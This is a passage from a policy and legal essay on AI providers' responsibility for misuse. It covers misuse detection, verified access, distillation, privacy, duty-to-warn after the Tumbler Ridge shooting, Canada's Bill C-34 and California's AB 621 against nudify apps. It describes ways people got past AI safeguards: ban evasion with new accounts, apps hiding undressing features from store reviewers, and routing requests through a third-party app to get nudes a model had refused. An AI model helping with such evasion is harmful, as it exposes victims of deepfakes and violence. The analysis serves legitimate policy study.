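| Google: unknown flaw in a login system | Analysis of criminals' own tools | A planned mass attack, which Google may have prevented |

Only one of these cases began with the classifier, and several depended on information from outside the service. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* lists partners and public sources among the company's usual sources of leads, along with its own detection tools and staff. OpenAI's *Cyber Operation* (2025) explains that the company linked a group of malware accounts to Russian-speaking criminals through their posts on the messaging app Telegram. In the Google case, the company does not think the criminals used its own model, Gemini.

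Most of these discoveries also came after the harm had begun. The figures for the Cambodian losses come from OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), which relies on what the scammers told ChatGPT, so they could be too high or too low. The companies choose which cases to publish, and Anthropic describes its own as the most notable and novel, not typical ones. Outsiders can't tell from the published cases what share of misuse goes unnoticed.

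Bans often moved the work elsewhere or only delayed it. The operator of the virus researchers' platform was back within days. ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister, but the user's later reports suggested that the campaign went ahead without ChatGPT's help. A consultant used Claude to design a phone surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service, but the finished system ran on local models, so banning the consultant did not shut it down.

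These cases involve governments and organised criminals, so they are weak evidence about what a single user with a phone would do after a refusal. The tips between WhatsApp, OpenAI and Anthropic also suggest a simple improvement, making it easy for providers to warn each other about customers they have banned. Providers would need to check these warnings, or one company's mistake could lock an innocent customer out of every service.

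### Verified customers for sensitive uses

The third row of the earlier table, in which only 100,000 accounts can use the risky feature, shows how *tiered access* reduces false alarms. Anyone can use the ordinary features, but customers have to prove who they are, and perhaps where they work, to use the dangerous ones, so the provider closely watches fewer innocent people.

Anthropic restricts many biology questions on its recent models and has concluded that "trusted user programs" are the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities. It also asks some users to verify their identity when it sees signs of unauthorised resale or access from an unsupported country, and bans those who fail.

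Microsoft reviews sensitive uses earlier, before a product or project is released, which is closer to a bank asking what an account is for. The company supported more than 450 such reviews in the year to June 2026, and staff who build custom systems for customers submitted about 30% of the cases. This kind of review suits a large contract much better than a service that anyone with a payment card can join within minutes.

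A customer whose account looks harmless can remove a model's safeguards by modifying it. Williams and colleagues expect that rules will have to require the original developer to reduce this risk, for example by limiting which modifications it allows. An API provider can enforce such limits as long as the modified model stays on its servers.

Verification has limits. The people in Anthropic's biology cases were working scientists, so a credential check might have reassured the provider. Their institutions were more informative than their names, since one project was planned for a military research institute. Someone who stole a verified customer's API key would also get that customer's permissions. And a capable researcher at a small university, or with no university, may be refused tools that a well-known laboratory gets immediately.

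### When the provider is the victim

Providers have a stronger interest in detecting misuse when it costs them money. *Distillation*, which means training one model on the answers of another, is a common method, but a competitor can use it to copy a model's abilities without permission. Anthropic attributed over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026 to operators affiliated with Alibaba, the Chinese technology company. The exchanges peaked at nearly 3 million a day, from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. Google (2026) also reports frequent attempts by private companies to extract its models, and it disabled the accounts involved.

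Anthropic looks for links between accounts, traces them to an organisation and acts against the whole organisation, rather than only banning accounts one at a time. It also built classifiers for this kind of copying and changed the product so that stolen answers reveal less of the model's reasoning. A provider could use the same tracing methods against an operator who keeps reopening a nudify app.

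Anthropic's measures against distillation don't show that it spends more on protecting its models than on protecting strangers, because no spending figures are given. The company also built classifiers for biology and weapons, where it has no sales to protect, and copying on this scale is easier to notice than one altered photograph among millions of requests. Still, Kraakman's case for gatekeeper liability depends on firms having too little reason of their own to act. AI companies already have a commercial reason to stop distillation, so a law is least needed there.

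The distillation cases also show the limits of what providers can prevent. Anthropic had strong reasons to stop Alibaba's operators, yet they moved to a second set of accounts soon after it banned the first. If a motivated company cannot keep out its largest abuser, providers cannot keep out every wrongdoer. A duty to take reasonable steps is therefore more realistic than a law that punishes them for each one who gets through.

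### Privacy, and the reasons not to look

People tell chatbots things they might hide from their families. Microsoft found that nearly one in five health conversations with its Copilot assistant concerned the user's own symptoms or someone else's. A duty to monitor would expose many such conversations. In the original example, about a thousand innocent accounts would come under review for each dangerous one.

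Monitoring can also expose the data of people who never chose the provider. Anthropic discovered that Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, had been secretly forwarding its customers' requests to Claude. In those requests, Anthropic's investigators found working passwords for several large Chinese companies and footage of a man whom someone was tracking through hundreds of cameras. The monitoring revealed that Moonshot was abusing its customers, but it also meant that a second company had read their secrets.

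European data protection law makes the conflict sharper. Javadi and colleagues argue that a provider that checks requests for signs of misuse takes on legal responsibility for any personal data in them. For sensitive data, such as information about someone's health or sex life, it would probably need that person's explicit consent. In the colleague's case, the provider would need her permission to check whether someone was abusing her picture, but could not identify her without examining it. A law that required monitoring and included safeguards could resolve this by giving providers a legal basis to monitor.

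Javadi and colleagues also noticed that European hosting rules could give a provider an incentive to "play dumb", as American aiding law does. A promise to keep no data also attracts customers, including honest ones.

The largest providers evidently look for misuse anyway, perhaps because they fear for their reputations or expect regulation. But the public evidence comes almost entirely from companies that look and publish what they find. If the operators of nudify apps mostly use small providers that do neither, the misuse reports cover the providers whose behavior a legal duty would change least.

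A law could remove most of the advantage providers gain from not knowing about misuse by applying the "should have known" test from dram-shop law. It could also guarantee that monitoring won't leave a provider worse off if it acts on what it learns. Neither rule would require employees to read everyone's conversations, because software could check requests as they arrive and flag some for human review. The provider could delete the rest after a short time. It could still process a hospital's patient notes without keeping a copy, but not requests from an app that alters photographs of real people.

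## Whether providers must warn or report when they see danger

A provider that monitors requests will sometimes find a user who seems likely to hurt someone. The provider can close the account, but that does little to stop a person who already has a gun. A mass shooting in Canada in 2026 made it urgent to settle whether the provider must also tell the police or the likely victim.

### What OpenAI knew before the Tumbler Ridge shooting

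On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed two members of her family at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, then shot and killed six people at a school before killing herself, as Weichel recounts in *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (2026). Another 27 people were injured, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026).

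OpenAI had banned her from ChatGPT eight months earlier. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, described the decision in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account in June 2025. Staff banned it for breaking OpenAI's rules and considered referring it to the police, but decided not to because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". The Republic gives the company's threshold as "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

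*Before Tumbler Ridge, Reporting Suggests OpenAI Made a Choice*, by Edelson, a law firm critical of OpenAI, cites reports that about a dozen employees reviewed the account and some wanted to contact the police. British Columbia's government alleges that the review team recommended a referral and the company's leadership refused, according to Weichel's *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (2026). No court has tested that allegation.

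Van Rootselaar got around the ban by opening a second ChatGPT account, which OpenAI discovered only after the authorities had released her name. The company contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, as the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026) reports.

By the time of O'Leary's letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria so that staff could refer a user who had not discussed the target, means and timing of an attack. O'Leary wrote that the company would have referred the account under the new criteria. OpenAI also promised a direct contact for Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Solomon then asked the company to recheck every message it had flagged in the past year, according to Osman's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (2026).

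### The lawsuits in California and Florida

Victims and their families sued OpenAI in California for negligence and for aiding and abetting the shooter. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that witnesses to the shooting filed 30 more suits in September, and that the province's premier blamed OpenAI for these suits because it had left mediation. The province filed its own suit later that month, arguing that "one telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy".

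OpenAI denies having any duty to warn the police, and it wants the courts of British Columbia to hear the cases. On December 3, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to keep the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations secret, except for tactical advice, weapons instructions and some identifying details, as Faisal reports in *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs* (2026).

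A fuller version of OpenAI's argument became public four days later. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively. It says ChatGPT refused the shooter's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). These numbers help OpenAI against the claim that ChatGPT encouraged her, but they help less against the claim that the company should have warned someone, because each refusal was also an occasion on which its software detected a problem. They do not show how many of those refusals anyone at the company knew about.

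OpenAI makes a similar argument about the Florida State University shooting of April 2025. It has asked a federal court in Florida to dismiss the widow's suit, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. It also raises a free speech defence. Lack of knowledge is harder to argue in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where staff had reviewed the account.

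### The duty of therapists

The usual model for a duty to warn is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, an outpatient at a University of California hospital, told his therapist that he intended to kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The clinicians notified the campus police, who questioned Poddar, found him rational and let him go. Poddar later killed Tarasoff. California's supreme court held that a therapist who determines, or should determine, that a patient poses a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person.

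Therapists' duty to warn or protect potential victims has since spread widely. In *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, Lior (2026) counts 29 American states that require therapists to do so, 17 that allow it, and four with no such rule. Lior proposes a narrow version of the duty for AI companies. How well it would fit them depends on the duty's three main elements.

People generally have no legal duty to protect a stranger from someone else's violence. Therapists are an exception because they have a "special relationship" with the patient. A chatbot company also has a continuing relationship with its user, who may tell it things nobody else knows, and it can end the service at any time. But it has not agreed to treat anyone, and no professional has assessed the user. OpenAI denies that it owes a therapist's duty, and these differences make that a serious argument. An API provider behind another company's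 app would have a stronger argument, since it may not know who the user is.

Lior thinks AI companies' weaker duty of confidentiality favours giving them a duty to warn or report. Therapists have to break a strict promise of confidentiality to warn a victim, but chatbot companies usually promise their users less, so their disclosures are easier to justify in law. Many users, however, probably expect more privacy than the law gives them.

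**Identifiable victim.** Poddar's target was easy to identify. A chatbot user may describe a shooting without naming a person or place, and then the company can warn only the police. Courts have disagreed about whether a therapist's duty extends to victims who are foreseeable but not identified. Even a clear target can be impossible to contact. The provider that alters the colleague's photograph can see her face but may have no way to learn her name.

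A therapist can take reasonable steps before calling anyone, such as questioning the patient, changing the treatment or seeking a hospital admission. A chatbot company can refuse requests, suggest a crisis line, suspend the account or contact the police. Lior discusses a suit by the father of Jonathan Gavalas, who died by suicide after what the complaint describes as a romantic relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot. The complaint alleges that Google's systems flagged his account 38 times in five weeks and that the company never restricted it. If that is true, Google failed to take even the steps that did not involve the police.

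The *Tarasoff* case also gives a reason to doubt that a report to police would have prevented the Tumbler Ridge shooting, because the campus police knew about Poddar and released him anyway. Canadian police would have received a report about violent conversations eight months before the attack, and what they could have done with it depends on what else they knew about Van Rootselaar and her access to guns.

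### What happened when states adopted the duty

Evidence on therapists does not support the assumption that a duty to warn saves lives. *Doing Their Duty* (Griffin Edwards, 2014) compared American states that adopted different versions of the duty at different times, and estimated that a mandatory duty to warn increased homicides by about 5%. The proposed explanation is that some patients hide violent thoughts or avoid therapy, and some therapists avoid patients who might be violent, so dangerous people get less treatment.

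That is a surprisingly large effect for a rule that directly concerns only people in therapy. States that imposed the duty may have differed from the others in ways Edwards could not measure. The study gives good reason to worry about lost treatment, but it is weak evidence of how many deaths a duty on chatbot companies would cause or prevent.

Daniel Givelber, William Bowers and Carolyn Blitch (1984), in *Tarasoff, Myth and Reality*, surveyed therapists and found that many also misunderstood the rule. They thought they had to warn the victim, although the court had required only reasonable care. AI companies could similarly treat a duty of care as a duty to report, because a police report is easy to document, while an attempt to calm someone down is hard to defend if it fails.

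### The American rule on child abuse images

The United States already requires online providers that know of apparent sexual abuse images of children to report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports on to the police. A large provider that knowingly and wilfully fails to report can be fined up to $850,000 the first time and up to $1 million after that.

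The law does not require providers to search for these images, partly for constitutional reasons. If the government ordered a company to search everyone's files, courts could treat the company as the government's agent and exclude the evidence for lack of a warrant. Many large companies still search voluntarily.

It also lets providers choose most of what a report contains, so a company can satisfy a reporting duty with a report that investigators can barely use. That matters for the woman who alleges that xAI's only tip about her stepfather included none of the images.

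Violent conversations are harder to report accurately than abuse images. A reviewer can usually recognise an abuse image from the picture alone, and possessing it is a crime. But a conversation about a school shooting may come from a novelist, a frightened pupil or someone planning an attack, and most of what they write is lawful.

Even reports of images can be wrong. In 2022 The New York Times described a father in San Francisco who had photographed his young son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google flagged the pictures and reported him. The police cleared him, but Google did not restore his account.

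### Canada's Bill C-34

In June 2026, Canada's government introduced *Bill C-34* (House of Commons of Canada, 2026), which would create a Digital Safety Commission and regulate large social media and chatbot services. The table compares the bill, as first introduced, with the two older rules.

| Choice | Therapists in California | Child abuse images in the US | Bill C-34, for violence |
|---|---|---|---|
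| Threshold | A serious threat against an identifiable victim | Knowledge of apparent abuse images | Reasonable grounds to suspect a risk of death or serious injury |
| Who receives the report | The victim and the police | The national center | The RCMP |
| Is reporting compulsory? | Yes | Yes | The commission would issue guidelines |
| Who reviews the case first? | The therapist | The provider decides | The bill leaves this open |
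| Protection for honest mistakes | Yes, for reasonable efforts to warn | Yes, except for misconduct such as malice or recklessness | No provision listed in its contents |

The bill would require the commission to issue guidelines on when a company "should notify" the RCMP, but it does not list following them among the duties of chatbot operators. Each operator would have to tell the commission what criteria it uses for reporting, "if any", and how many times it notified the police. The bill also does not require companies to search for harmful content, though regulations could make them block uploads of child abuse material.

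Its suggested threshold is much lower than the one OpenAI used in June 2025. The company needs only grounds to suspect a risk, and the danger need not be imminent. Van Rootselaar's account would probably have met that threshold, but so would the accounts of many people who never hurt anyone.

A separate duty would apply when a user expresses suicidal thoughts or an intention to seriously hurt someone. The chatbot would have to interrupt the conversation immediately and direct the user to a crisis service where they could talk to a person. This duty would not involve the police. California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, similarly requires operators to refer suicidal users to crisis services.

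The bill covers chatbots that the public can reach through a website or app and that can simulate a lasting human relationship. A company that only supplies the model behind someone else's chatbot would not obviously count as its operator. If a dangerous user reached the model through a small app, the duty would fall on the app's operator, and only if the app was regulated.

The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026) reports that British Columbia wanted a stronger bill. Geist (2026), a critic of the bill, objects in *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* that it leaves dozens of important issues to later regulations. A parliamentary committee was still examining the bill in early December, and MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) expected changes.

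### The case against compulsory reports

The most immediate danger of reporting is a police visit to someone who has done nothing wrong. Edelson notes OpenAI's concern that officers arriving unannounced could distress a young person. Because violence is so rare, searching for signs of it produces false alarms. Human review can remove many of them, but reviewers see only what the user typed, and even trained therapists struggle to predict violence.

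Users may also stop confiding in a chatbot that could report them. OpenAI's filing may show how easily they can leave. According to IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026), Van Rootselaar complained about the newer ChatGPT after a series of safety responses and said she would use other AI tools. OpenAI says her use of ChatGPT then fell by more than 90%. This is a defendant's account of one user, and she was reacting to the chatbot's answers, not to a threat of being reported. But if safer answers can drive a dangerous user to another provider, the risk of being reported to the police could too, and that provider may not monitor for danger.

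Geist (2026) argues in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* that a reporting duty would encourage companies to watch their users more closely. The same logic could extend to emails and stored documents, which also pass through intermediaries. Department of Justice Canada's *Bill C-34* (2026) lists protection against unreasonable search among the rights that the bill may affect. A duty that applies only to what a company already knows reduces this danger but, like the law on aiding, rewards ignorance. Lior expects courts to reject ignorance as an excuse when it is deliberate and the risk of serious harm is clear.

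These objections are strongest against a duty to report every suspicion, and much weaker when a trained reviewer has read a specific threat against an identifiable person or place and believes the user may carry it out. A legislature could require a report in those cases, permit one in less certain cases, and protect the company from liability for honest mistakes in both. It could also require a crisis referral at a lower threshold, since an unnecessary referral does far less harm than an unnecessary police visit.

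Geist would start by making companies publish their reporting criteria and the number of reports they make. Bill C-34 would collect much of this information, but counting reports does not show whether they were justified. Judging that would require the police to record what they found when they followed up and to share the totals with the commission.

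## App stores and apps that make fake nude images

Apple and Google approve and list face-swap apps, but the photos that users upload to those apps, such as a picture of a colleague, don't pass through the app stores. The two companies therefore have no conversations to report or images to refuse. Since January 2026, a California law known as AB 621 has put pressure on companies in this position to drop apps that exist to make fake nudes.

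### What a store can see

When a developer submits an app, the store receives the finished program, a description, screenshots and the developer's answers to questions about the app's content. Reviewers can try the app. Once it is on sale, the store also learns which searches lead to it, how much money it makes and what users complain about.

That is enough to catch the crudest apps. *Dangerous by Design*, an April 2026 investigation by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project, describes one called Magic AI, which Google's store advertised to people who searched for "adult AI". Anyone who opened the app could tell what it was for from a template named "AI remove clothes", illustrated with the same woman dressed and naked.

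Other developers hide the feature. Many apps fetch their menus from the developer's server each time they start, so the developer can show reviewers a photo filter and show paying customers an undressing tool a week later. The program on the phone stays the same, so the store has nothing new to review.

A store can get around part of this by testing apps as a customer would. The Tech Transparency Project opened new accounts, downloaded apps, uploaded AI-generated photographs of women who do not exist, and asked the apps to undress them. Apple and Google could do the same with a random sample of apps each month, and also pay for subscriptions, which the testers did not do. The tests would still miss some hidden features, such as those that appear only in certain countries. They also can't show how people use an app. A tool that will put any face on any body may be used almost entirely for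 birthday jokes.

The stores can control their own search and advertising without inspecting any apps. When the testers typed terms such as "undress" and "deepnude", both stores suggested further searches that led to more nudify apps. In three of the seven searches on Apple's store, the top result was an ad for an app that could make nudes. Apple sells and places those ads itself.

### Thirty days to stop supplying

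California already let people sue anyone who made and disclosed a sexual deepfake of them. In August 2024, David Chiu, San Francisco's city attorney, used other laws to sue some of the largest nudify websites, but found that he could not pursue the firms that kept such sites running. He sponsored AB 621 to change that. *Concurrence in Senate Amendments* (Zohar, 2025), an analysis for the state Assembly, gives the familiar reason for pursuing suppliers, that the perpetrators are frequently "anonymous, overseas, or judgment-proof".

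The California Legislature's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), as enacted, defines a "deepfake pornography service" as any site, app or similar product whose "primary purpose" is making sexually explicit pictures or videos of people by digital means. The law treats whoever runs one as having created and disclosed the material, and presumes that the operator knew the person shown had not consented, unless the operator can produce that person's written consent. Telling users not to upload pictures of people without their permission is not a defence.

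A supplier comes under a similar presumption in four steps:

1. The person shown, or a public prosecutor such as a city attorney, sends the supplier evidence that it is serving a deepfake pornography service that breaks the law.
2. The evidence names the service, describes in general terms what the supplier provides to it, and includes the sender's contact details. It goes to a customer service email address or another channel that the supplier displays prominently on its website.
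3. The supplier has 30 days to take "all necessary steps" to stop. A court can allow more time for a police investigation.
4. If the supplier carries on, the law presumes that it knowingly facilitated the wrong or recklessly aided it.

The duty in AB 621 depends on notice, but it concerns a whole business instead of a single picture. It also departs from the Supreme Court's decision in *Cox*, where continued service after repeated warnings did not prove intent. Under AB 621, much the same facts are enough unless the supplier can rebut them.

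Only the victim or a prosecutor can start the 30-day period. A newspaper article about a nudify app does not start it, although the article might help a plaintiff prove what the store knew. A store that removes the app within the 30 days avoids the presumption, but a victim who can prove the store's knowledge or recklessness in some other way can still sue.

A victim who wins can recover what the defendant earned from the material. She can also recover either her actual losses, including distress, or statutory damages of $1,500 to $50,000 for each work, which can rise to $250,000 if the defendant acted with malice. She may also receive punitive damages and legal fees. A prosecutor can claim $25,000 per violation, or $50,000 with malice, without proving actual harm to anyone. California's general law on unfair competition, which Chiu had relied on before, allows at most $2,500.

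The statute does not define what counts as one violation, and for a large company that matters more than the penalty amounts. If each app counts as one, a store that ignored notices about eight apps would owe $200,000, a negligible sum for Apple. If each picture counts, the store would owe $25 million for a thousand pictures.

The law exempts internet access providers from liability for merely carrying traffic, but this exemption does not cover app stores, web hosts or payment firms. Another clause exempts any conduct protected by federal laws, including Section 230, so the unsettled question of whether taking a commission counts as publishing matters here too.

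### Which apps exist mainly to make nudes?

The law would clearly cover Magic AI, at least if its template worked as advertised. But the law's definition of nudity requires visible genitals, nipples or similar detail, so an app that only puts a colleague in a bikini is not covered, however humiliating the result.

Face-swap apps are a harder case because an app with no specifically sexual features can do what a nudify app does. The Tech Transparency Project tested one called FaceTool, which Google's store rated suitable for all ages. When testers supplied pictures of a clothed woman and a topless one, the app put the first woman's face on the second woman's body without any warning.

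AB 621 does not specify whether an app's purpose depends on its design, its advertising or what customers do with it. Suppose people make 1,000 face swaps a day with an app and 700 of them are sexual. The app's primary purpose is to make fake nudes if judged by use, but to swap faces if judged by design. The developer and the API provider could count the swaps, but the store can't, and neither can a victim who has one picture. She would find it easier to build a case against an app with a hidden undressing tool, since a developer who hides a feature from reviewers probably expects customers to want it.

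The definition also affects what she has to prove about the picture. The operator of a dedicated service counts as having disclosed it, even if the man keeps it on his phone. If he used an ordinary face-swap app, she has to show that someone made the picture available to the public, and sharing it in a group chat may not qualify.

Grok clearly falls outside the definition because it also answers questions and writes code, and making nudes is not its primary purpose, even if it makes many. A notice about Grok would therefore not start the 30 days for Apple. Sherman calls Grok a nudify app, but the Tech Transparency Project left it out of its April count because the app refused to undress the women in the test photographs. Uncensored AI, another app in Apple's store, warned testers that xAI might process their uploads and then made a woman topless on request. Its developer in Tokyo replied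 that "we had no idea" Grok could produce such pictures. He said he had tightened the settings and confirmed that the app still used Grok. In these tests, the same model therefore produced a nude image through one app after refusing to do so through the other, and neither app was plainly a deepfake pornography service.

A narrow definition makes sense because a supplier that receives a valid notice has to stop serving the customer altogether. That is a reasonable response to Magic AI but an extreme one to a chatbot with millions of lawful users, where the sensible remedy is to make the company fix one feature. AB 621 has no such intermediate step. Apple reportedly achieved something similar informally by threatening to remove Grok, but a store can choose whether to make that threat.

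### TechNet's objections

TechNet, which lobbies for technology companies, opposed the bill to the end. It objected that the bill did not define who "provides a service" to a nudify site, and that the phrase could cover electric utilities, landlords and perhaps cleaning contractors. Zohar describes the intended targets as intermediaries such as hosting providers, payment processors and firms that promote content. The final text does not list these intermediaries, and it exempts only internet access providers. A court would probably find that cleaning an office does not enable a website to operate, but the legislature could have avoided the dispute with a clearer definition.

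The bill's supporters gave a better answer to TechNet's concern about notice, which was that an anonymous call to a helpline might start the clock. Amendments in September 2025 added the required channel and the three pieces of information. A firm benefits from the channel only if it displays it prominently. The sender still does not have to prove that she is the person in the picture, although the evidence as a whole must be "sufficient". In a letter quoted in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Deepfake pornography* (2025), TechNet acknowledged that earlier changes had met another of its concerns by confirming that the law covers only ongoing services.

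The dispute over damages was more fundamental. TechNet argued that a supplier could owe as much as the site's operator for harm the operator caused. It proposed letting victims sue only the site, while public prosecutors could seek substantial penalties from suppliers. The legislature kept victims' right to sue suppliers.

TechNet's concern about proportion was reasonable, since a small web host that overlooked one email could face claims from thousands of strangers. But under its proposal, the colleague could have sued an operator she probably could not find, and any penalty would have gone to the state. Deterrence would also have depended on how many cases prosecutors chose to bring. Fixed awards that start at $1,500 give courts some room to treat a careless host more lightly than the person running the site. Zohar also compares the bill to a California law that makes hotels liable for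 their own conduct if they knowingly allow human trafficking on their premises, such as by continuing to rent the room.

### From the first report to the hidden network

The first count of these apps came less than a month after the law took effect. The Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises*, published in late January 2026, found 47 apps in Apple's store and 55 in Google's that could show women naked, partly naked or in minimal clothing. Four more counts followed that year.

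| When | Who found or named the apps | Apps | Removals reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 47 Apple, 55 Google | More than two dozen by each company |
| April | Tech Transparency Project | 18 Apple, 20 Google | 15 by Apple, 7 by Google |
| July | San Francisco city attorney | 8 Apple, 5 Google | At least 3 by Apple |
| October | Tech Transparency Project | 135 in total | 25 by Apple, 6 by Google |
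| November | Wired | Over 400 apps and websites | 19 by Apple |

The July round was the first in which a prosecutor invoked the law. TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting* (2026) reports that on July 16, Chiu sent both companies letters demanding that they remove the 13 apps. He warned of civil penalties and gave the companies 28 days to get in touch, according to InternetUA's *Apple та Google мають видаляти додатки для оголення зображень людей* (2026). He also accused them of processing payments for unlawful purchases after almost a year of warnings. Apple replied that it had removed three of the apps and was closing their developers' accounts.

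A city attorney is a public prosecutor under AB 621, so letters like these can start the 30-day period if they contain the required evidence and go through the right channel. In that case, the deadline would have been August 15. In December, Sherman was still urging state attorneys general to act against the stores.

The October investigation, also published under the title *Broken Promises* (2026), tested which apps a child could reach. The Tech Transparency Project set up two accounts in each store for an imaginary 13-year-old boy and turned on parental controls for one of them. It tried 14 search terms and tested the first 15 apps for each. By then both stores had blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake". The searches still turned up 135 apps because terms like "face swap" and "AI photo editor" worked.

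On October 16, three days after the group asked Apple for comment, the company announced a ban on apps that generate "nonconsensual intimate imagery" and a stricter rule against hidden or dormant features. Sherman points out that Apple's policies already prohibited nudify apps. The stricter rule on hidden features is more useful, because it lets Apple remove an app for deceiving reviewers without judging the app's primary purpose.

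In early November, Wired reported on a network of apps and websites that used this kind of deception. *Nudify apps are hiding in plain sight on the Apple App Store* (Gangwar, 2026) describes them as posing as innocent tools and revealing a deepfake menu after installation. Researchers traced the network to Chinese developers and a Hong Kong company, KeLing Technology. Sherman puts the total at over 400 apps, but that figure includes websites. Apple removed 19 apps, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026). The network may have been running long before October, so its discovery does not mean that the new rule had failed.

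### What the $3.9 billion counts

The October investigation reported that the 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads and $3.9 billion in revenue, according to data from AppMagic, an analytics firm. The $3.9 billion, which campaigners have repeated since, is the apps' own worldwide revenue, although Sherman describes it as money that Apple and Google made. If the stores took the full 30% commission on all of it, their share would be about $1.2 billion.

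Most of that money may not come from fake nudes. Radar Digital's *Apple and Google* (2026) explains that the total covers everything the apps sell, including conventional photo editing. The 38 apps found in April had earned about $122 million over their lifetimes. The wider search explains the thirtyfold rise in six months more easily than a boom in fake nudes would, because it added terms like "AI video generator" and so brought in much more popular products. The 135 apps average about 40 million downloads each.

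*AI Nudifiers continue to reach millions and make millions* (Mantzarlis, 2025) estimated that the whole nudifier economy was worth up to $36 million a year. That is a yearly figure for a different set of services, so it cannot be compared directly with the $3.9 billion. The share of the $3.9 billion that came from sexual images is unknown, but if it were 1%, the total would be $39 million and the stores' commission would be at most about $12 million.

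The count of 135 apps has a similar problem because it includes apps that can only add a bikini or lingerie. The Tech Transparency Project did not specify how many could make full nudes, according to EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026). Apple objects to calling ordinary editing tools nudify apps. That objection is fair for the revenue figures, but it does not change what an ordinary editor has done if it undresses a classmate in a photo on request.

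### Fewer apps, or only different ones?

The numbers in the table cannot show whether supply rose or fell during 2026. The April investigation tested the top ten results for seven searches, while the October investigation tested the top 15 for 14 searches, so the October one would have found more apps even if nothing in the stores had changed. Removal counts cannot show the change in supply either, because if a store removes 13 apps in a month, developers may list 13 new ones in the same month.

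The pattern suggests that the stores mostly acted on apps that others reported to them. In January and April they removed apps after reporters or campaigners sent lists, but later searches kept finding others. Removal is also incomplete, because the apps that Apple and Google took down still worked on phones where testers had installed them. An API provider could have stopped every copy at once by refusing the apps' requests.

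Some of the named apps became more restrictive. In January, testers could use DreamFace to make a woman appear topless and RemakeFace to put her face on a topless body. By April, both apps produced nothing more revealing than a bikini. The Istanbul developer of another face-swap app said it had added safeguards after hearing from the Tech Transparency Project. Counts of removed apps don't include these changes, which may be worth more than removal because they make the app safer for people who already have it.

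AB 621's role in these changes is harder to establish. The law took effect in the same month as the Grok scandal and the first investigation, so bad publicity could explain the early removals. Only the July letters clearly applied the law, and they concerned 13 apps. Fear of lawsuits may also have led the stores to tighten their reviews in ways an outsider would not see.

A better test would repeat the same searches every month, with new accounts and the same number of results, and count apps that make full nudes separately from those that add a bikini. Testers would pay for subscriptions, because developers often offer the worst features only to subscribers. They would also record how long an app stays in the store after a notice and whether its developer returns under another name. Comparing the apps in a prosecutor's letter with similar apps that the letter left out would help separate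 the notice's effect from other causes. If both groups shrank, the duty would be having an effect beyond the listed apps.

Even a fall in the number of apps would be an indirect measure, since users can move to websites. The study of the Milwaukee gun shop was persuasive because it counted guns recovered from criminals, no matter which shop had sold them. The nearest equivalent for fake nudes is to ask people what has happened to them. Common Sense Media's *Teens told us they're not just seeing AI nudes — they're making them* describes a nationally representative survey of 1,314 American teenagers about fake nudes and undressing apps. A survey like that, repeated every year with the same questions, could show whether fewer teenagers were making the pictures or appearing in them.

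### Age checks at the store

Several states want app stores to protect children by checking users' ages. Utah passed the first such law in March 2025, and Texas followed within months. Both laws require stores to verify users' ages and get a parent's consent before a minor downloads an app or buys something in it. California adopted a less strict law in October 2025, which doesn't require anyone to show a document. Whoever sets up a device enters the user's age, and the operating system sends apps the user's age group. As signed, the law applies from January 2027.

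In December 2025, days before the Texas law was due to take effect, federal judge Robert Pitman blocked it on First Amendment grounds while the case continued. Texas appealed. Pitman compared the law to making every bookshop check each customer's age at the door. It applied to apps of all kinds, so an adult would have had to prove their age to download a newspaper's app. California's version demands much less of adults, which should make it easier to defend.

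The October tests suggest that age checks alone would do little about nudify apps. The stores already had the boy's age, 13, on all four accounts. The weak point was the apps' age ratings, which both stores base on what developers report about their apps. Engadget's *Apple and Google reportedly still offer dozens of AI ‘nudify’ apps* (2026) reports that DreamFace was rated for ages nine and up in Apple's store and 13 and up in Google's.

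Parental controls reduced the number of such apps the boy could reach on Apple's store from 61 to 24. They did not help on Google's store, where the supervised account reached 51 and the unsupervised one 47. The testers, playing the parent, approved any app with a suitable rating. A real parent would see the same description and rating, and a developer who can mislead a professional reviewer can also mislead a parent. Purchases with gift cards also went through without alerting the parent's account, which Apple said should not happen.

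A law that penalised developers for false age ratings, or made stores test the apps they rate as suitable for children, would address the problem more directly than checking every user's age, and would cover far fewer apps. Neither approach would have stopped the man who altered his colleague's photograph, because he is an adult.

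## Model hosts, downloadable models and payment firms

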